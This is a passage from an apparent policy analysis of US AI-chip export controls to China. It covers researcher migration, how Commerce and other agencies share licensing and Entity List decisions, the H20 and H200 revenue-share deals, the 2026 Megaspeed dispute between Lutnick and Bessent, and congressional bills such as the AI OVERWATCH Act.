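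Sheehan and Zhuang also tracked individual researchers, which gives better evidence about those who had already moved. The 2019 sample of 675 researchers included 100 of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. This is close to the historical pattern, in which around 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates stayed long term.

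Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for companies and 40 are professors. The ten who went to China include two founders of start-ups, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. One of the ten is Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, in 2023. The percentage who left can therefore understate how much a single departure matters.

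The figures also show the scale of the inspector general's concern. A license requirement covering all 100 researchers would have imposed paperwork on the 87 who stayed in order to control what ten others might take to China. In practice it would have covered fewer people, since many of them probably had green cards and most were not designing chips. But any similar requirement would also burden many people to reach a few.

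Researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were uneasy for reasons unrelated to chip thresholds, including long delays in renewing visas, suspicion of espionage and customs officers searching their phones and computers. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Chinese companies had also become more attractive employers as their models improved. Making visas easier to renew would probably help American recruitment more than changing the limits on TPP.

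Researchers who never come to the United States are harder to count. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, examined the careers of about 200 researchers who had written papers for DeepSeek. They found that more than half had never left China to study or work. DeepSeek could therefore recruit most of these researchers without attracting them back from the United States.

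### Moving to get chips

Scarce computing power could push researchers out of China, because those who wait weeks for enough chips to test an idea may prefer a laboratory where they can test it the same day. Justin Lin complained that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power at Alibaba, but his complaint does not show that researchers leave for this reason.

Companies have moved some staff out of China, for mixed reasons. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had asked hundreds of its cloud computing and AI employees in China to consider transferring to other countries. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore in 2025 and dismissed much of its staff in China. The move also made it easier for Manus to accept American investment and serve foreign customers, so access to chips explains at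 most part of the decision.

There is also some evidence of movement in the other direction. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that Nvidia planned a research center in Shanghai, partly to study what Chinese customers needed under the US limits. Nvidia said it was not sending chip designs to China. If the center employs people who would otherwise have worked in California, the controls have moved some research jobs to China. But Nvidia described a need to understand its customers there, not a shortage of engineers at home.

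Nobody has yet separated these effects from the other influences on where researchers live. A difference-in-differences study could compare Chinese researchers whose work requires thousands of chips with Chinese theorists who need hardly any, before and after the controls tightened in October 2023. Both groups face the same visa rules and political tensions. The 2022 edition of the talent tracker is too early for this test, and the group of 100 that Sheehan and Zhuang followed had already left China.

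Moving abroad would not necessarily give a researcher access to more chips. A ByteDance researcher who transfers from Beijing to Singapore still works for a restricted company, so she would have to join a company from another country to escape the limits. ByteDance can also rent chips abroad for researchers who stay in Beijing, although the November 2026 rule makes that harder.

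## How US agencies share the decision and where they have disagreed

BIS answers to the Commerce secretary, but it shares decisions on AI chips with departments that weigh sales, security and relations with China differently. Those departments can contest a license or propose a company for the Entity List. Commerce still has the most influence, because its officials process license applications, chair the committees and write the regulations. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary complained on television about how Commerce had used that influence.

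### Deciding on a license

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes Commerce responsible for licenses and calls for it to involve other departments. BIS still follows the steps for doing this that President Clinton set out in Executive Order 12981 in December 1995.

Suppose Nvidia applies to send 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. BIS refers the application to Defense, State and Energy, and each recommends approving or refusing it. If a department does not answer within 30 days, BIS can assume that it has no objection. If the departments disagree, they can take the application through three committees and then to the president:

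| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | BIS sends the application to the other departments | 9 days |
| Review | Each department makes a recommendation | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | A chair whom the Commerce secretary appoints | 14 days, plus 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days, plus 5 to appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days, plus 5 to appeal |
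| President | The president alone | |

These deadlines add up to 90 days. The clock stops in some circumstances, for example while officials wait for the applicant to answer questions, so a difficult application can take much longer.

Commerce is strongest at the Operating Committee, because it holds the chair and the chair does not need a majority. If Defense, State and Energy all want to refuse the 10,000 H200s, the chair can still approve them, and the other departments must appeal to stop the sale. At the next two levels Commerce has one vote in four and can be outvoted. But an appeal needs the signature of a Senate-confirmed official, so departments tend to save appeals for cases their leaders care about.

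Commerce also writes the license review policy before any application arrives. Under a presumption of denial, a Defense official who wants to refuse a sale can cite the regulation, but under case-by-case review the official has to argue for each refusal. The January 2026 change to case-by-case review for the H200 therefore weakened the position of departments that wanted to refuse sales, although it did not change the committees.

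### Adding a company to the Entity List

A separate body, the End-User Review Committee, controls the Entity List. Its members are Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Commerce chairs the committee, which adds a company by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote.

The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. It does not have to prove a crime. Any member can propose a name. Once the chair circulates the proposal, the committee has 30 days to vote unless all members agree to wait. A department that loses the vote can appeal to the same assistant secretaries, cabinet board and president who hear license disputes.

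When Treasury takes part, the committee has five members, and State, Defense and Treasury can together outvote Commerce and Energy. Without Treasury, State and Defense need Energy's vote to outvote Commerce. The US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements, has no vote.

### What it means to hold the pen

Officials say Commerce "has the pen" for the Export Administration Regulations, meaning that it drafts them and other departments can only comment. Treasury can propose a chip rule and the White House can order one, but exporters don't have to obey it until Commerce's BIS issues it. Similarly, a vote to add a company to the Entity List has no legal effect on exporters until BIS publishes the change.

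The department that drafts a rule has real influence over the result. It chooses the number at which a limit begins, which customers to exempt and how long existing data centers have to comply. The other departments then argue about that draft and may not notice what it leaves out.

Because Commerce drafts the rules, it can also delay a decision after it has lost the argument, by asking for more analysis, offering several versions instead of one or returning to the president. Rule-writing has no deadline like the 90 days for licenses, so the other departments cannot win simply by waiting. These steps can be reasonable, because a badly drafted rule can cover the wrong products, as BIS discovered when it accidentally controlled technology for servers in 2022. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling careful drafting from obstruction until long afterward.

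### Defense takes the industry's side in 2020

Defense has not always wanted tighter controls. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2020 that Commerce had withdrawn a draft rule on Huawei after Defense objected and Treasury raised concerns. The draft would have required a license to sell Huawei foreign-made products with more than 10 percent US content, instead of the existing 25 percent.

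Defense officials reportedly feared that American chip makers would lose revenue that funded research. Mark Esper, then defense secretary, said publicly that the government had to keep those companies' supply chains in mind. The industry makes the same argument about research, but the Defense Department had no commercial stake in chip sales. The argument was more persuasive then than it is for Nvidia now, because Huawei's suppliers, unlike Nvidia, did not have customers waiting for everything they could make.

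The objection delayed tighter limits only briefly. In May 2020 Commerce restricted Huawei in another way, by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories used American equipment to make for the company.

### Replacing the Diffusion Rule with deals

When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said the rule would burden companies and stifle innovation, which is a Commerce concern. It also said the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, which is a State concern. The administration preferred to negotiate with governments one at a time, and that month it announced large chip deals in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

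Bloomberg reported that some officials worried the deals would send so many advanced chips to the Gulf without firm safeguards against diversion to China. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, answered that an inspector could visit a data center and count the racks, which are too large to smuggle easily.

Sacks's answer deals with physical smuggling but not with renting chips remotely. An inspector can confirm that every chip is in place without learning whether a company in Beijing is using them. His argument would have been stronger alongside a rule on remote access, which BIS did not issue for another 18 months.

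### The H20 and a 15 percent share

The government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it was restricting the H20 because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. By July it had agreed to license them, and officials gave different explanations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick emphasized keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the trade talks with China, called the H20 "a negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London.

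If the controls are meant to be traded away, Chinese negotiators have good reason to ask the United States to lift more of them, and American officials will find it harder to persuade allies that the chips are dangerous.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down. Bessent defended the arrangement and suggested it could be a model for other industries.

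Lawyers doubted that the revenue share was legal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a license application. The government could argue that the companies paid voluntarily, but a payment made to get a license looks a lot like a fee. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected 15 percent or more of the revenue, but the government had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, so a 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million.

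### No to Blackwell, yes to the H200

Nvidia also wanted to sell China a cut-down Blackwell chip, reportedly the B30A, with about half the computing power of its best product. Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that his advisers talked him out of raising the sale when he met Chinese President Xi Jinping at the end of October. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick reportedly opposed it.

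Five weeks later, on December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would allow exports of the H200. The same day, the Justice Department publicized a smuggling case involving H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, and the prosecutor called such chips "the building blocks of AI superiority." Allowing exports is consistent with prosecuting smuggling, because the law punishes shipping without a license whether or not officials would have granted one. But a defense lawyer could reasonably ask how dangerous the chips were.

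This time the government's share was 25 percent, and officials gave it a sounder legal form. The government collects it as an import duty when the chips enter the United States for testing, and the Constitution allows import duties. Trump's proclamation exempted chips for American data centers, so the duty falls mostly on chips that will be re-exported.

The duty does not address the security objection, because each chip remains just as useful to a Chinese developer. At most, it reduces the number of chips buyers can afford. A budget of $1 billion buys about 33,300 H200s at $30,000 each, but would buy about 26,700 at $37,500, the price if Nvidia passed on the whole duty. The duty also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. If exporters had delivered all 879,000 chips that Commerce had licensed by May 2026, at $30,000 each, the duty would have raised about $6.6 billion.

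### Licenses for companies on the Pentagon's list

Other departments can also slow Commerce down, as happened with the first H200 applications. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that State was still holding up licenses after Commerce had finished its review, because State wanted stricter conditions.

Later Commerce approvals conflicted with a list that Defense keeps. Section 1260H of the 2021 defense act requires the department to name companies that it believes work with the Chinese military, though a listing does not prohibit exports to them. According to the House committee's figures in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, four companies on the list (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD) accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent.

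Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the share "astonishing," Outlook India reports. It is less surprising given that only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when Commerce approved the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Pentagon had added the other three companies in February 2026, withdrawn the addition and restored it in June. Tencent's chips made up 17 percent of the total.

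Still, Commerce knew from the February listing what some Defense officials thought of Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. It approved everything that Tencent, Baidu and BYD asked for, but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips that Alibaba requested. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, which found that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, some of which had ties to suppliers of the Chinese military. Commerce replied that it was following the January rule. Defense reviews such applications, so it must have accepted them, objected and been overruled, or failed to object in time, but it is not publicly known which.

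Additions to the Entity List had meanwhile stopped. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held back listings for DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*. The pause followed the trade truce of autumn 2025, under which Washington also suspended for a year a rule that extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

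### The case of Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. Officials suspected it of passing chips to China and worried about Chinese companies renting them. The company denies wrongdoing, and by early December 2026 nobody had announced charges against it.

On November 16, Commerce and Justice took the unusual step of describing an open investigation. They wanted to correct "inaccurate information," in the words of the statement from the Department of Justice (2026). Reporters' accounts, mostly from unnamed officials, fill in what happened between the departments:

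| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation of Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspect the company with Singaporean officials | Joint statement |
| After June 2025 | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement |
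| Autumn 2025 | White House and intelligence officials start pressing Commerce to act | Axios |
| May and August 2026 | Trump approves action against suspected diversion twice | Axios |
| November 5, 2026 | Trump approves action a third time | Axios |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS files the rule that adds Megaspeed to the Entity List | BIS |

The departments' dispute is about the 17 months between the inspection and the listing. *The New York Times* reported that Commerce stopped its investigation and passed the case to Justice after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the investigators. Commerce officials denied that their leaders had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the inquiry, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). Commerce also claimed that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations and that its own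 penalties had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

Only prosecutors can bring criminal charges, so handing a case to Justice makes sense if investigators suspect a crime. But that does not explain why Commerce left Megaspeed off the Entity List, because the committee needs much less evidence to list a company than a prosecutor needs to charge one. Commerce might sometimes hold back a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed already knew it was being investigated, since agents had visited it and interviewed its chief executive.

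It is much less clear how many chips the delay let through. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so an earlier listing would mainly have blocked sales by other suppliers, such as server makers and resellers. It would not have removed the chips already in Megaspeed's data centers or stopped Chinese customers from renting them.

### The meeting of November 5

In May 2026, Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, circulated a classified memo about Megaspeed and its links to Nvidia. Reporters later wrote that US intelligence officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working for China. China denied it, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

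Several cabinet members met in the White House Situation Room on November 5. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), an Axios article, reported that Bessent asked why Megaspeed was not on the list, and Lutnick replied that he would look into it. Their second article, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), published the same day as the first, drew on six senior sources who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. Rubio, Greer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sided with Bessent. Lutnick seemed to agree, then said he needed to check with the president.

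The group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Lutnick warned that they would start a trade war with China, and the others answered that China was already doing what he feared. According to the sources, Trump told them to go ahead, but outside the room Lutnick proposed to "develop some options and come back."

Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other claims. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026) reports that CNN had its own account of a confrontation from two people familiar with the meeting. Most of these sources appear to have favored the controls, and the two Axios articles disagree about Lutnick's reply to Bessent. Details such as who said what are less certain than the main point, which Bessent soon confirmed himself.

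On November 13 Bessent told CNBC that Treasury, State, Defense and the Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months. He said Commerce "has the pen" and reporters would have to ask about its internal processes. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* called his remarks an unusually public rebuke.

The complaint is partly fair, but not all four agencies in favor had a vote. The Trade Representative has none, and nobody has reported Energy's position. State, Defense and Treasury would have had a majority only if the committee counted Treasury's vote. Accounts of the dispute describe meetings between senior officials but mention no formal proposal to the committee, which could have forced a vote within 30 days. Bessent also did not depend entirely on Commerce, because Treasury keeps its own sanctions list, which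 freezes a company's assets and bars Americans from dealing with it. Using that list would have been much harsher and would have needed its own legal grounds.

Bessent also said Trump had made clear that China should not get Nvidia chips "above H100s." But Trump's policy allowed the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory bandwidth. Bessent may have meant Blackwell chips, which Trump has said he wants to keep from China.

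The most important uncertainty is what Trump had decided. An official told Axios that Lutnick had previously met Trump alone to change his mind about the limits. If Trump gave firm orders in May and August, Commerce ignored them. If he changed his mind after talking to Lutnick, then Lutnick had taken a lost argument to the president, as the licensing procedure lets any cabinet secretary do. Trump's public remarks fit the second possibility at least as well as the first. According to Horsley's *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports*, on November 16 he described one view as not wanting to "insult" China and the other as getting "down and dirty," and said he could not call either wrong or right.

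### A rule that BIS said others wrote

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House staff who coordinate security policy. Agencies almost never put such a statement in a press release. The release is dated November 15, although press reports put the announcement on the 16th.

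White House staff often shape regulations and departments routinely comment on one another's drafts, but agencies do not normally publicize this. The sentence may simply be giving credit, but three days after Bessent's complaint it reads more like Commerce declining responsibility. It also shows that Commerce's control over drafting depends on the president, who can let another department do it.

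Commerce still keeps most of the practical power over the rule. BIS signed it, will read the comments and will issue the licenses. It must also decide whether an operator has to add together the computing power it rents to several Chinese companies. A lenient answer would weaken the rule more than most changes Treasury could have made to the text.

Some critics doubt that Commerce wants to enforce strict limits. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* repeats a *New York Times* allegation that Lutnick had tried to weaken the restrictions. The newspaper connected this with a data center planned in Malaysia for a Chinese technology company. The data center's operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to his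 family affected his decisions. Nobody has shown that they did, and Lutnick's stated fear of a trade war would be enough to explain the delay.

BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies 18 days after the Oval Office meeting and four days after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The companies now need a license for any item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny points out, did not claim that any had occurred. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba, which owns one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, called its inclusion a mistake.

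### Lutnick in early December

Lutnick was still Commerce secretary in early December, and Trump had reportedly said in November that he would not replace him. Lutnick had agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 10, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*. On December 1, Republican senator John Kennedy said Lutnick was no longer willing, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said the committee could compel him. The next day a White House official said Lutnick would testify after all, on a new date, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee*.

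Scott had also ordered Commerce to keep all its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed. Those records are better evidence than the testimony on some questions, such as whether anybody formally proposed Megaspeed for the Entity List before November. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* cites former officials who allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Internal messages could support that allegation or show that the evidence was weaker than the officials remember.

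### Taking the numbers out of Commerce's hands

Congress can limit Commerce's discretion by writing chip limits into law. It tried in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority access to advanced chips. The Senate's text also set a policy of denying licenses to export chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to countries of concern. Nvidia lobbied against the bill with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the annual defense bill. BIS adopted a milder form of the priority rule in January 2026, when it required exporters to certify that H200 sales would not delay American orders.

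The AI OVERWATCH Act is the successor to that effort. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. It would have made Commerce notify Congress 30 days before approving certain sales, so that Congress could block them with a joint resolution. This power would be limited because the president can veto a joint resolution. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never stopped a sale that way.

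Senator Jim Banks put his version into the Senate's defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By then the proposal had moved toward banning chips outright. Lau and colleagues described a November text that would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. In early December the proposed ban covered Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

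The length of the ban makes a large difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's best chips doubles about every 17 months, so an 18-month ban could end when Blackwell is two generations old. Trump has already suggested selling it to China at around that age, so an 18-month ban would mostly stop him from selling it sooner, while undoing a permanent ban would take a new law.

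The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips abroad. The industry had called such tracking untested and perhaps impossible. Nvidia then announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can locate its processors. Tracking would help with smuggled chips, but not with remote access, such as customers in Shenzhen logging in to a Malaysian data center. A third bill, the MATCH Act, deals with chipmaking equipment.

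The politics changed in November. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, and the board reinstated him on November 23 after pressure from Trump. According to Lau and colleagues, the reinstatement added momentum to the bills. Democrats had also just won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added the provisions on overseas data centers to the AI OVERWATCH Act without endorsing the bill.

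On December 3, Scott gave the last approval needed to attach all three bills to the final defense package. Neither house had yet voted on the package, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades. Opponents wanted Congress to leave out the chip provisions. Former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) argued in the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the provisions would harm the American chip industry.

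A limit set in law binds even a reluctant Commerce secretary, but it can go out of date before officials are free to change it. Congress made this mistake with computer exports in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which required exporters to notify Commerce before sending computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China, and let other departments object. To raise the figure, the president had to report to Congress and wait 180 days. Officials had to raise the limits repeatedly, and Congress cut the wait to 60 days. Chip limits in the new bills will face the same problem unless the law says how officials can revise them.

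### Whether missions explain the positions

Horsley's NPR account gives the usual explanation of the 2026 dispute, which is that Commerce is "in the business of promoting overseas sales," while departments such as Treasury want a tougher line on China. If that were the main cause, each department's position should stay fairly stable across disputes.

Commerce has not consistently favored chip exports. Its International Trade Administration is responsible for promoting exports, while BIS's stated mission covers national security, foreign policy and the economy. Under President Biden's Commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, BIS wrote the strict controls of 2022 and 2023. Lutnick reportedly opposed selling the cut-down Blackwell in 2025. His main reported argument in November 2026 was about a trade war, and Greer, the official responsible for trade negotiations, disagreed with him.

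Treasury changed sides even more clearly. In 2025 Bessent used the H20 in trade talks and praised the 15 percent arrangement, but in 2026 he led the push for tighter controls, though Treasury's mission had not changed. He could reconcile the two positions by saying that weak chips are worth trading but the best ones are not, or that Rubio's memo changed his view of Megaspeed. Either reason would rest on particular chips or evidence, and another department could share or reject it.

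Defense's positions in 2020 and 2026 may be consistent, although they appear to conflict. In 2020 the department wanted chip makers to keep the revenue that paid for research, and in 2026 it wanted to cut off a suspected supplier to China. Both positions follow from wanting American forces to have better technology than their rivals. Losing Huawei as a customer seriously affected several chip makers in 2020, whereas losing one Singapore customer would matter very little to a company with Nvidia's revenue.

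The State Department's position is harder to determine because Rubio is both secretary of state and national security adviser. In November 2026 he took the opposite view from Lutnick, although the department manages relations with Beijing and might be expected to share Lutnick's worry about provoking it. Rubio may have been speaking more as national security adviser. If so, the National Security Council, which is supposed to settle disputes between departments, would also have a strong preference in this one.

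A department's mission seems to determine which reasons it considers legitimate more than which side it takes. Commerce can cite sales, security or the truce with China, all of which are within its remit. Procedure has a steadier effect, because only the department with the authority to act can be accused of failing to act. If Treasury had that authority, Bessent would have had to explain why Megaspeed was still not on the list the day Trump flew to meet Xi.
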